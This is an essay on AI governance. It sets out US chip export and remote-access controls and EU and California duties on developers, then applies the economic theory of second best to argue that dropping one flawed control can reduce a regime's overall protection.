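# When removing one flawed control makes AI safety rules less protective

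## The controls on AI and what makes one flawed

Governments limit dangerous uses of artificial intelligence with several rules at once. The United States requires licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips, and since November 2026 it has also required them for chips that go to foreign data centres renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The European Union and California place duties on the developers of the largest models. Each of these rules is a control, a requirement meant to prevent some harm from AI, and all of them have known faults. Dropping a control because it doesn't seem to work can be a mistake, since other controls may depend on it even if it looks useless or harmful alone. The loss of protection then becomes apparent only after the control is removed.

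Something like this may have happened in the United States. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. BIS never enforced the scheme, and four months later it announced that it would not. A separate rule, in force since November 2023, required a licence for chips going to Chinese-owned firms outside China, and companies began to ask whether BIS still enforced that one, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS confirmed that it did on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). By then the best American chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, according to NTD's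 *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. How many chips went is unclear. Trump administration officials dispute that there was ever a gap, as Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) notes, and the lawyers Liu (2026) consulted for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction.

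### From chips to models

An AI model such as a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's output is good enough. Developers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The largest training runs take more than 10^25 of them, a one followed by 25 zeros.

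Ordinary processors are too slow for the job, so developers use thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units. The chips are kept in data centres, which are large buildings with the electricity, cooling and cabling to make them work as one machine. Developers don't have to own the chips or the buildings. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud charge by use for access to chips over the internet, and the customer may be on another continent. Export lawyers call this kind of use remote access.

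Anyone who has a trained model's weights and enough chips can run it, and copying the weights costs almost nothing. Chips are easier to control, which is why so much regulation starts with them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, gives four reasons. Sellers can withhold computing power from a buyer, and regulators can measure it. Large training runs need buildings so big, and so much electricity, that outsiders can find them, sometimes from satellite images. Very few firms make the equipment. Nvidia holds 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that the leading factories use to print them.

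### Who must do what in December 2026

Chip licences, introduced in October 2022, are the oldest of the present controls. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip to China or certain other countries, including those under an American arms embargo, needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security. So does anyone abroad who resells the chip to those places. A company in another country, such as Malaysia, counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. In November 2026 the Bureau extended the requirement to all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt from this extension. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which sets out the change, lists the harms it is meant to prevent: better weapons of mass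 destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, theft of algorithms, and disinformation.

A licence requirement allows exports that the Bureau approves, so how much it restricts depends on the Bureau's decisions from month to month as well as on its text. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes congressional records of licences for Nvidia and AMD chips that the Bureau approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress in July that exports of Nvidia's H200, one of its most powerful chips, had been minimal so far.

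A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring a licence for the chips rather than for the rental. The requirement applies whenever the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs the licence. Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must check who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the duty starts above a fixed total of processing power, in one data centre or across several linked ones. The Bureau also runs this control, and the harms are the same.

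Under this method, the rule on renting depends on the rule on selling. A data centre whose chips were beyond the reach of American export law would need no licence, whoever its customers were.

Presidential orders of 2021 and 2023 pushed for a general know-your-customer rule, which would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign renter. The second order is no longer in force, and Curl and Rozenshtein listed the idea as "in flux" in March 2026. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that the House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would bring cloud access directly under export-control law.

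Unlike the chip rules, duties on developers apply to the company that trains the model, whatever chips it used. The best known are in the European Union's AI Act, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties. In California, a law called SB 53 allows the state's Attorney General to sue developers for up to $1 million if they fail to report safety incidents or to follow their own published safety frameworks. Britain has no such statute; its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers. Duties on developers address a broader range of harm than the chip rules do, covering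 accidents and misuse by anyone, including customers of a law-abiding firm in a friendly country. A defect in one large model can also pass into every application that other firms build on it.

Model weights are the least regulated part of the chain. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the export of certain weights, but the November 2026 rule deleted that control. The Trump administration has instead acted case by case. In 2026 it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities and a reported way to bypass their safeguards.

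A regime is all the controls that affect the same harm, so its membership depends on which harm is meant. For example, chip licences and the European duties belong to one regime if the harm is a cyberattack that a powerful model makes possible, since both lower the odds of it. If the harm is Chinese military use of AI, the European duties are barely part of the regime.

### Four flaws and four actions

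A control is leaky if people can get what it restricts by another route. American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, lists the leaks in the chip rules: smuggling, purchases through subsidiaries and middlemen, and sales by foreign suppliers in allied countries with looser rules. Enforcers have no good way to track chips in large numbers. Customer checks are leaky too, according to Ansari, because a renter whom one cloud provider turns away can split the work among several. But leaks are a matter of degree, and a control that only causes delay may still be worth having. The think tank notes that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed the other side's technology without preventing it, and concludes that chip controls can slow China but not stop it.

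A control can also be badly aimed, covering the wrong activity or missing the right one. The European threshold is fixed, while the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so it covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. It can also miss dangerous models, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation. Nobody independently checks the figures that developers report. Chip licences are badly aimed in a different way, because chips have many uses. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that withholding them hinders medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work.

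Some controls are flawed because they impose too great a burden for what they do. Export controls make companies pay for compliance and lose foreign customers. Cloud providers that track their clients' activity closely may expose training methods that those clients regard as trade secrets. Extensive testing requirements delay new products and are harder on small developers than on large ones. A control with these drawbacks may still be very effective at preventing harm.

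The most serious charge against a control is that it is harmful alone, meaning that the expected harm would be greater with only that control in force than with no control at all. Curl and Rozenshtein think this is possible for any rule that nobody can enforce, because it creates "the illusion of oversight" and burdens honest firms while dishonest ones carry on. Developers may also tune their models to pass a required test without making them safer, which falsely reassures people. Critics bring the same charge against the chip licences because they encourage China to build its own chip industry, and because a shortage of chips may have led the Chinese developer DeepSeek to learn to train models cheaply. Other analysts think the fear of a self-sufficient China is overblown. The two sides disagree about the size and timing of the effect, and the evidence so far does not settle the dispute.

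Many controls have more than one of these flaws, and identifying the flaws does not by itself determine the remedy. Whoever is responsible for a flawed control can keep it, repair it, replace it with a different control against the same harm, or remove it. Repairing a control means changing its terms while it remains in force. For example, the licence duty for rented chips is in effect a repair to a leak in the chip licences.

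Whether a control counts as removed depends more on what happens in practice than on its legal form. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, but it was in effect removed in May 2025, when it became widely known that the Bureau would not enforce it. The Bureau had also promised a replacement, but if a replacement takes eighteen months to arrive, the control is still removed in the meantime.

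### Protection, cost and rivalry

Comparing these actions requires a measure of what a regime achieves. That measure is protection, the amount by which the regime lowers expected harm. Expected harm is the severity of each possible bad outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Protection doesn't include the regime's burdens, such as lost sales, paperwork, reduced privacy or slower research. A government will eventually want to weigh protection against these burdens, and may reasonably give up a little protection to save a lot of money. It can't do this sensibly if its judgement that a control "isn't working" already mixes the two.

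When an American chip maker loses customers to a Chinese one, the lost revenue is a cost. The switch may also reduce protection, because expected harm may rise if no American control covers the customers' new chips.

Chip controls raise a further difficulty because governments also use them to get ahead of rivals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has described its 2022 and 2023 rules as limits on China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". Its announcement of the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), cites both national security and a commitment to promote "the global adoption of American technology". (An executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents.) The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the rule partly because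 it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026).

These aims overlap, since the Bureau's own list of harms includes a hostile army with better weapons, but they also conflict. Licences for H200 sales to China bring revenue to Nvidia and may keep Chinese developers on American hardware, but they also give those developers more computing power. Stricter checks on renters may prevent misuse while sending business to cloud providers in other countries. Anyone who reports that a change to the chip rules succeeded should therefore say which aim it served, because a larger market share is not evidence of better protection.

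### Marginal contribution

Let S be the set of controls in force, and v(S) the protection that the set gives: expected harm with no controls, minus expected harm with S. The marginal contribution of one control, i, is then

v(S) − v(S without i)

This is the protection lost when control i is removed and the others stay, so it is the right quantity for deciding whether to remove i. The protection control i would give if it were the only control is v({i}). People easily confuse the two quantities when they argue about whether a control "works", and the two can differ in sign.

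In this hypothetical example, a regime consists of a chip licence and a check on data centre customers. The expected harm with no controls is set at 100. The figures below are invented.

| Controls in force | Expected harm | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Chip licence only | 90 | 10 |
| Customer check only | 102 | −2 |
| Both | 60 | 40 |

The licence alone achieves little, scoring 10, because most of the people it stops from buying chips rent them instead. The customer check alone makes things slightly worse, scoring −2, because anyone dangerous can still buy chips and a few renters move to providers that keep no records. Together, the two controls close both routes and score 40. The check's marginal contribution when the licence is in force is therefore 40 − 10 = 30, and a reviewer who removed it because of the −2 would lose three quarters of the regime's protection.

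A government cannot add up the marginal contributions of several controls to learn what it will lose by dropping them all at once, because the sum can be too low or too high. Suppose two inspections catch mostly the same offenders, so that each is worth 25 alone but the two are worth only 30 together. Removing either one lowers the total by 5, which suggests that removing both would lower it by 10, but the actual loss is 30. In the chip example the sum is too high, since the licence contributes 42 and the check 30, though the whole regime gives only 40.

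Real values of v are hard to obtain because expected harm includes disasters that have not happened, and nobody can observe the same year with and without a given control. Analysts can often establish only the sign of a control's marginal contribution, or whether that contribution is larger or smaller than what the control achieves alone.

The value of v also has to reflect how people behave, including how they respond when a control disappears. "The others stay" means that their legal text stays, but v(S without i) also depends on whether officials keep enforcing them and companies keep obeying them. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, gave little or no protection alone, since the Bureau never enforced it. If the officials who deny that there was a gap are right, its marginal contribution was also about zero. But if chips did flow to Chinese subsidiaries because exporters thought that the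 2023 duty had lapsed as well, then dropping an unenforced rule reduced protection, and a sentence in the May 2025 announcement saying that the older duty still applied might have preserved most of it.

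## What the theory of second best proves

A customer check that does harm on its own but helps when combined with a chip licence is an example of an old problem in economics. Economists in the 1950s could list the conditions under which an economy would make the best possible use of its resources. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, two economists at the London School of Economics, proved that when something prevents a government from meeting one of these conditions, meeting the others may make matters worse. Many economists had assumed that, because no real economy met all the conditions, a government should meet as many as it could.

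James Meade, who taught at the same school, had already used the phrase "second best" in a book on trade, and Lipsey and Lancaster generalized the idea. According to Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, Lipsey remarked one morning that writers on customs unions were "all discovering the same theorem" in different forms, and by Lipsey's account Lancaster had a proof that afternoon. The theorem held, but the haste left errors in the printed mathematics, which a later version corrected.

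### The theorem

Suppose a government wants to make some quantity F as large as possible. F depends on n variables, x₁ to xₙ, and an equation G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describes which combinations are possible. In the economic version the variables are amounts of goods, F is the welfare of the whole community, and G describes what the economy can produce. Write Fᵢ for the extra welfare from a little more of good i, and Gᵢ for what producing that little more takes out of the economy's capacity. At the best attainable point,

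Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ for every good i.

The left side is the rate at which consumers are willing to swap one good for another, and the right side is the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. If the two rates differ, a shift in production would raise welfare. Lipsey and Lancaster called these the Paretian conditions, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, because an economy that meets them can't make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

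Now let a monopoly, or a tax that nobody can repeal, break the condition for good 1:

F₁ / Fₙ = k · G₁ / Gₙ, where k is not 1.

The government must find the largest F all over again with this extra constraint. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, goes through the derivation step by step. Each of the other conditions acquires a correction factor:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = (Gᵢ / Gₙ) × (1 + μHᵢ/βGᵢ) / (1 + μHₙ/βGₙ)

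Here β and μ measure how tightly the production limit and the new constraint bind, and Hᵢ measures how far a little more of good i would shift the broken condition. The old rule for good i is still right only if the factor equals 1, and usually nothing makes it equal 1.

Lipsey and Lancaster write that the other conditions are then "in general, no longer desirable". They are comparing the old rule with the best setting still attainable, not with the present one. So a government that follows the old rule will usually fall short of the second best, but it may still improve on what it has.

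Popular illustrations of the theorem tend to use things that obviously need all their parts. Gradoz imagines a cook who forgot to buy chocolate for a chocolate cake and would do better to visit a bakery than to bake without it. The theorem is more surprising than such examples suggest. Wiens points out that F and G are continuous, so a small change in any variable changes the total only slightly. In such cases, people naturally expect a move closer to the ideal to improve the result.

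### Tariffs on two imports

The best-known application in the 1956 paper concerns a small country that produces one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z, at fixed world prices. Tariffs on the imports lead its people to buy too much X and too little Y and Z. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarises what he and Lancaster found. If the tariff on Z can't be changed, the best tariff on Y depends on which goods are complements (used together) and which are substitutes (used in place of each other). Abolishing the tariff on Y, as a believer in free trade would do, removes one of the two faults but isn't necessarily best.

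| How people consume Y | Best tariff on Y | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Together with X | Higher than the tariff on Z | Dearer Y also discourages X, which people buy too much of |
| In place of either X or Z | Between zero and the tariff on Z | Dearer Y sends some buyers to Z, which helps, and some to X, which doesn't |
| Together with Z | Negative, so a subsidy | Cheaper Y leads people to buy more Z, which they buy too little of |

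Suppose a government starts with equal tariffs and abolishes the one on Y. This does harm if people consume Y together with X. If they consume Y together with Z, it helps but doesn't go far enough.

In *Generality versus Context Specificity*, Lipsey gives numbers for a case like the one in the middle row, with three goods that matter equally to consumers. If one tax is stuck at 10%, the best rate for the other is 4.8%. Abolishing the other tax lowers welfare if it starts below 9.8% and raises welfare if it starts higher. By Lipsey's formula, abolishing a 4.8% tax costs the country only about 0.02% of its income, but the loss grows quickly with the size of the stuck tax. If the stuck tax is 100%, the best rate for the other is 33%, and abolishing it from that rate costs nearly 1% of income.

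Goods can interact even when their uses are unconnected. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) repeats the exercise for consumers whose enjoyment of each good doesn't depend on how much they have of the others. The results hardly change. With one tax stuck at 10%, removing a second tax of up to 9.6% lowers welfare. With the first stuck at 100%, removing a second tax of up to 61% does. The goods still draw on the same limited resources, so a tax on one changes how much people buy of the rest. Two AI controls with no obvious connection may likewise depend on the same few inspectors.

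### How the interaction decides the sign

A smaller example shows the logic without any economics. Let x and y measure how far two rules depart from their ideal settings. Positive numbers mean that a rule is too lax, negative numbers that it is too strict, and zero is ideal. The loss from the two faults together is

L = x² + y² + xy

If both rules were ideal the loss would be zero, but x is stuck at 1. The best attainable y is then −0.5, where the loss is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. An official who "corrects" y to its ideal value of 0 raises the loss to 1. The outcome depends entirely on the last term, as replacing or deleting it shows:

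| Last term | Loss with y at −0.5 | Loss with y at 0 | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +xy | 0.75 | 1 | Harmful |
| −xy | 1.75 | 1 | Helpful |
| None | 1.25 | 1 | Helpful |

Each of the three rows describes one rule that is too lax and another that is too strict, and AI controls could plausibly fit any of them. Suppose developers under-report how much computation they used in training and nobody checks. A legal threshold set below its ideal level would then catch some models that under-reporting would otherwise hide, so raising it to that level would do harm. This is the +xy case, in which the strictness of one rule makes up for the laxity of the other. In the −xy case, the strictness makes the laxity more damaging. For example, if an over-strict chip licence drives buyers into a rental market with lax checks, relaxing the licence would help. If the lax rule concerned something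 unrelated, such as labels on AI-generated adverts, the two rules might not interact at all.

How far a rule deviates matters as well as the sign. With +xy, correcting y to 0 does harm only if y starts between −1 and 0. From −1.5, the same correction lowers the loss from 1.75 to 1, though stopping at −0.5 would lower it further. In the tax example, the break-even rate of 9.8% is also about double the best rate of 4.8%. A badly excessive rule may therefore be worth correcting even where some excess is useful.

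If x can change after all, setting both faults to zero gives a better outcome than anything in the table, so this argument is no reason to keep two faults that a government could remove together.

### The search for general rules

A government rarely knows the interaction terms, so economists have looked for rules of reform that don't require them. The simplest is to reduce the largest distortion first. This works for taxes when all goods are substitutes, because the best rate for any one tax then lies between the highest and lowest of the others. But if people consume Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the tariff on Z, so cutting a high tariff on Y to match the tariff on Z lowers it too much.

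Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1976 that reducing all distortions in the same proportion will generally raise welfare. In the small example, halving both faults, from x = 1 and y = −0.5 to x = 0.5 and y = −0.25, cuts the loss from 0.75 to about 0.19, because it moves both straight toward the ideal. The rule doesn't require knowing which goods are substitutes, and Lipsey exempts it from his complaint about unrealistic assumptions on that point. But he asks how anyone would measure an equal reduction in a tax, a monopoly and a shortage of information. The rule also requires the government to change every fault at once, and in a second-best problem at least one of them can't be changed.

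The economists Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued in 1965 that if two parts of an economy have no effect on each other, a fault in one gives no reason to depart from the usual rules in the other. Lipsey accepts this but says he knows of few, if any, real cases in which anyone has demonstrated such separation. *Incentive separability* (2023) uses a different kind of separation. It proves that it is always optimal to remove distortions between decisions that are "incentive-separable", which roughly means that a planner can rearrange them without changing anybody's temptation to break the rules. Few AI controls would easily meet this condition, since most of them work by changing what evaders find worthwhile.

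Arnold Harberger, an economist who did much to develop cost–benefit analysis, thought in 1971 that the difficulty was manageable in practice. He reasoned that a small policy change affects only some activities and that only some activities are distorted, so an analyst needs to study only the distorted activities that the policy affects. He judged that there would usually be few. Lipsey thinks nearly every activity is distorted in some way, and knows of no evidence that a typical policy affects only a handful. They disagree about facts, and would have to settle the matter case by case. Harberger's procedure is useful either way, because it directs the analyst to the places where an interaction could change the answer.

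Lipsey objects to such rules on three grounds. Most of the rules cover only one sort of fault, typically taxes, so nobody knows whether they still hold when monopolies and missing information are present too. Many depend on assumptions that real economies don't satisfy. All of them leave out effects on technology, even though a small change in the rate of growth can eventually outweigh everything else. The last objection is especially relevant to AI because chip licences may have such an effect: people dispute whether they push Chinese developers towards cheaper training methods.

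Governments sometimes apply a general rule where it fails. Lipsey describes advisers who tell a developing country to stop subsidising its sugar producers. This advice would be sound if there were no other subsidies. But when American producers keep their subsidies, the country loses its sugar industry to them, and its former sugar workers stay unemployed.

### What to do in ignorance

In 1977 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng advised that officials who know too little to tell in which direction the best setting lies should still follow the first-best rule. He called this condition "informational poverty". Others have since relied on his argument, including a 2008 report by the Australian government's Productivity Commission, which concluded that ignoring the other distortions would be "close to the mark".

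Ng starts from a graph of welfare against the departure from the first-best rule. If the rest of the economy has no faults, the graph is a hill with its peak at zero, and Ng thinks it reasonable to assume that the slopes get steeper further from the peak. A fault elsewhere in the economy moves the hill to the left or the right, and the official doesn't know which. A small step from zero away from the new peak loses more welfare than an equal step towards it gains, because the slope is steeper on that side. If the hill is equally likely to have moved either way, stepping loses welfare on average, so she should stay at zero.

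His claim holds in the small example. Suppose x is stuck at 1 and the last term is equally likely to be +xy or −xy. The interaction then averages to zero, so the expected loss is 1 + y² and the best choice is y = 0.

The first of Lipsey's two replies is that Ng's official begins at zero, with no flaw in her own rule, whereas a real official begins at the present rule and doesn't know whether the best setting is above or below it. By Ng's own reasoning, a small step in either direction has a negative expected value, so the real official should leave the rule alone. Lipsey concludes that Ng's argument, if sound, favours the status quo, whatever it is.

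When an official doesn't know the best setting, Ng assumes that it is equally likely to lie on either side of the first-best rule, while Lipsey assumes that it is equally likely to lie on either side of the present setting. In the small example, if y is now −0.5 and the best value is either −0.5 or +0.5, moving to zero lowers the expected loss from 1.25 to 1. If the best value is either −1 or 0, keeping y at −0.5 is better. Which assumption is more reasonable depends on how the present setting came about. Officials who have adjusted a rule for years based on experience have probably brought it near a useful level, even if they can't explain why it works. There is no such reason to trust a setting left over from a hurried compromise.

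Lipsey's other reply is that the hill's slopes can't keep getting steeper. If they did, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole country's welfare to nothing. In reality, once people stop buying peanuts, a higher tax makes no difference, so the slope must start to flatten somewhere. Beyond that point, a step towards the peak raises welfare more than a step away lowers it, so an official who doesn't know which way the peak lies should expect to gain from a small change in either direction.

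The curve does flatten, but perhaps only at rates too high to matter. In Lipsey's example with a 10% tax, the flattening starts at a rate of 105.9%, which he concedes is "of little practical value", though he thinks an economy with more goods and more faults might behave differently. He also uses the shape of the curve to reject another popular rule, that two small distortions are better than one large one. His 2007 example was that tariffs of 50% on both imports would leave the country worse off than a tariff of 100% on one and none on the other. But his welfare formula gives the opposite ranking until the two equal tariffs reach roughly 800%. W. C. Woo, who defended Ng in 2010, argued that the first-best rule still applies to modest departures. Lipsey's stronger objection is about the starting position. He accepts Woo's claim for an economy with a single small fault but denies that any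 real economy is like that.

Controls on AI may well reach the flat part of the curve sooner than taxes do. Once everyone who wants to evade a control already can, weakening it further does no harm, and a small repair may achieve nothing.

### When several instruments are justified

A government that can't correct every fault may do better with several overlapping policies than with one. Bennear and Stavins (2007), in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, identify two broad situations in which this is so. In the first, there are several market failures and the government can correct only some of them at any one time. In the second, the government faces an outside constraint, often political, that it can't remove. For example, if voters will accept only a low pollution tax, a subsidy for cleaner equipment might be worth having, although a full tax would have made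 it unnecessary.

Bennear and Stavins add that the combinations governments actually use are not necessarily justified. They looked at policies on energy efficiency, toxic chemicals and fisheries. Bennear (2024), in *Robert N. Stavins (1948–)*, recalls that they found little research to support the particular mixtures in use. A government that faces a fault it cannot remove has a reason to consider a second instrument, but it still has to show that the instrument, at the chosen strength, makes up for that fault.

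Climate policy shows how adding a second control can help or be pointless, depending on how well the first one works. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, the government fixes total emissions and firms buy and sell permits to emit. Arik Levinson, an economist at Georgetown University, studied what happens when the government adds conventional rules to such a scheme. If the price of permits already makes firms do more than a rule requires, the rule is redundant. If the rule requires more than the permit price would induce, firms that obey it need fewer permits, and other firms can use the spare ones. The cap still determines total emissions, but meeting it costs more. Where the cap is weak or badly enforced, however, the additional rule may produce most of the reduction in emissions.

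A policy can also reduce protection because of what it leaves out. American environmental law has often set strict standards for new plants and lenient ones for existing plants. Bennear reports Stavins's argument that this ends up lowering environmental protection and raising costs, because firms can avoid the strict standard by keeping dirty old plants running instead of replacing them. The standard for new plants might be excellent if old plants faced it too. A legislature that can't tighten the rules for old plants should consider whether a milder standard for new ones would bring cleaner air.

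### Beyond economics

Lipsey and Lancaster noted in passing that their theorem concerned every problem of maximisation, and Wiens accepts this. To apply the theorem to a new subject, one has to say what the variables, the goal F and the limit G stand for there, and show that the reasoning has the same structure. Wiens does this for political philosophy by imagining a society with levels of freedom f, equality e and security s, each between 0 and 1. The society's value is f × e × s, and the limit f + e²s² = 1 means that more of one leaves less room for the others. In the ideal society, f is about 0.67, and e and s are each about 0.76. Wiens then supposes that the society can't reach the ideal balance between freedom and security, and concludes that it shouldn't aim for the ideal balance between freedom and equality either.

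The example is less successful than the general argument. Both of its ideal balances reduce to the same equation, f = 2e²s², so a society that violates one cannot satisfy the other, whereas the theorem is about conditions that a government could still meet but shouldn't. The theorem doesn't depend on this example, and another writer has since applied the same model to epistemology in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*.

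Wiens's account of which obstacles the theorem's warning applies to is more useful for judging controls. In his model, the warning doesn't apply to a ceiling on one good. If equality can't rise above 0.6, the society should raise security to about 0.96 to compensate, keep freedom where it was, and leave the balance between freedom and security at its ideal. Nor does the warning apply when equality and security become generally harder to achieve, in which case the society has somewhat less of both. It applies when the obstacle disturbs the balance between two things, as a tariff does when it changes the price of one good relative to another.

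Many faults in AI controls look more like limits on how much a control can do. A regulator has only so many inspectors, or a licence stops only some of the chips. In that case, a reviewer can still take the weak control as it is and adjust each of the others until further changes add no protection. But she can't rely on a fixed setting worked out for a regime in which every control functioned. For example, a threshold set when someone verified developers' figures may no longer be right if that checking stops.

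The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the ideal may be a good guide if one describes it in the right terms. If each option is a list of features that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better, then the best attainable option is plausibly also the closest to the ideal. But controls on AI aren't good in themselves. Governments want them for the harm they prevent, so a regime that keeps nine of its ten controls doesn't necessarily protect about as well as the original.

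### From welfare to protection

The proof doesn't depend on prices or markets, so it holds for protection as well as for welfare. If a government can't repair one control, repairing or removing another may lower the regime's overall protection. The economist's benchmark is harder to transfer, because economists know what a good's price would be in an efficient market and can see which way a tariff departs from it, but nobody knows the ideal threshold for training computation or the ideal strictness of a chip licence. A reviewer who calls a control "too strict" is therefore often talking about its cost.

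The theorem also doesn't show how often a government does harm by correcting one fault among several, only that it can. It applies to new controls as well as old ones, since adding a sound control to a faulty regime can lower protection too. Anyone who cites "second best" as a reason to keep a flawed control therefore has to name the other fault and explain how the two interact, because otherwise the same argument could be made for keeping any control.

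Critics have long made a similar complaint about the theory itself. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the Cato Journal, argues that the theory is fit for "blackboard demonstrations" but can't advance debate on public issues, which require plausible reasoning more than proof. Lipsey agrees that policy advice can't be purely scientific and calls it an art. He rejects the charge that his theory excuses any intervention, replying that competitive markets are the best known way of allocating resources, so departures from them need well-reasoned arguments. That presumption in favor of markets comes from long experience with them. Regulators lack comparable experience with AI controls, most of which are only a few years old, so they would have to justify any presumption for or against them on other grounds.

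Lipsey is more hopeful about questions narrower than the welfare of a whole society. An adviser who has to cut emissions by a given amount at the least cost can measure the results, and can ignore or roughly estimate most side effects. Protection is also a narrower aim than welfare, because an analyst can ask whether a control prevents harm without putting a value on lost sales or slower medical research. But protection is harder to measure than emissions, since the worst outcomes haven't happened. An analyst could ask an even narrower question, such as how many restricted chips reach buyers who aren't allowed to have them. Officials might be able to check that number, but it would miss any buyer who switched from smuggling chips to renting them.

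## Finding out which controls rely on each other

Because buyers can switch routes, anyone reviewing a control has to consider every way of causing the harm, including ways the control's designers never had in mind. The reviewer names the harm, lists the routes to it, and marks which control covers each route. She then marks what each control needs from the others to work. The resulting dependency map doesn't require an estimate of expected harm, so she can draw it before anyone has quantified protection.

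### Drawing the map

Suppose the harm is that a Chinese military laboratory trains a model for cyberattacks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes earlier work that names three short-term ways around chip controls: smuggling, using chips that the controls don't cover, and renting from a cloud provider. Over a longer period, the same work expects people without the best chips to find uses for larger numbers of weaker ones. The November 2026 rules deal with a further possibility, which is to design a chip and have a factory in another country make it. A first version of the map might look like this:

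| Route | Main control | What that control needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips openly | Chip licence | A classification that covers the chip; honest statements about who will use it |
| Buying through a front company or reseller | Licence duty for Chinese-owned firms abroad; exporters' customer checks | Ownership records |
| Smuggling | Inspections and prosecutions | Records of where chips should be; investigators |
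| Renting | Licence duty for chips in data centres with large Chinese customers | The same classification; ownership records |
| Having a foreign factory make chips | Checks by factories on chip designers | The same classification; ownership records |
| Combining many weaker chips | Very little, since these chips fall below the licensing limits | |
| Copying a finished model | Case-by-case restrictions | Test results that show which models are dangerous |

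Chip classifications and ownership records each appear three times, so a change to either would affect several controls at once. The last row links two controls that seem unrelated. Officials who restrict access to a dangerous model need to know that it is dangerous, and they may learn this from tests that a different law requires.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts controls by the job they do instead of by route. It distinguishes three jobs in a regime that monitors all large collections of AI chips: getting new chips into monitored data centres, finding chips that are already hidden, and preventing misuse of the monitored ones. If the first job is done perfectly, the second is needed only once, when the regime begins, because no new chips can be hidden afterwards. If governments later stopped tracking new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones indefinitely.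 Koopmanschap and Barten applied this scheme to eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals paid most attention to chips already under monitoring. But if nobody can find the hidden ones, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

### Controls on alternative routes

Suppose a company that is not allowed to have advanced chips can still get computing power by buying chips or renting cloud capacity. Without controls, each route would yield 100 units. A chip licence cuts the yield from buying to 20 units, and a rule for cloud providers cuts the yield from renting to 30. The company takes whichever route yields more.

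| Controls in force | Buying yields | Renting yields | The company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Licence only | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Cloud rule only | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Both | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Together, the two controls reduce the total from 100 units to 30, but either one alone leaves it at 100. Such controls are complementary, meaning each is more effective when the other is present.

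Once both are in force, the company is already renting, so tightening the licence until buying yields 0 or relaxing it until buying yields 30 changes nothing. Only a stricter cloud rule would help, and only until renting yields 20, when the company would go back to buying. A government could therefore spend years closing the last smuggling channels and gain no protection.

The example assumes that the company can use only one route. If it could add the two routes together, it would have 200 units with no controls, 120 with the licence, 130 with the cloud rule and 50 with both controls. The licence would then remove 80 units with or without the cloud rule, and the cloud rule would remove 70 with or without the licence, so neither would rely on the other.

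Real cases probably lie in between. Large training runs work best on chips in one place, but Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models that are small by current standards (up to 10 billion weights) on chips spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections.

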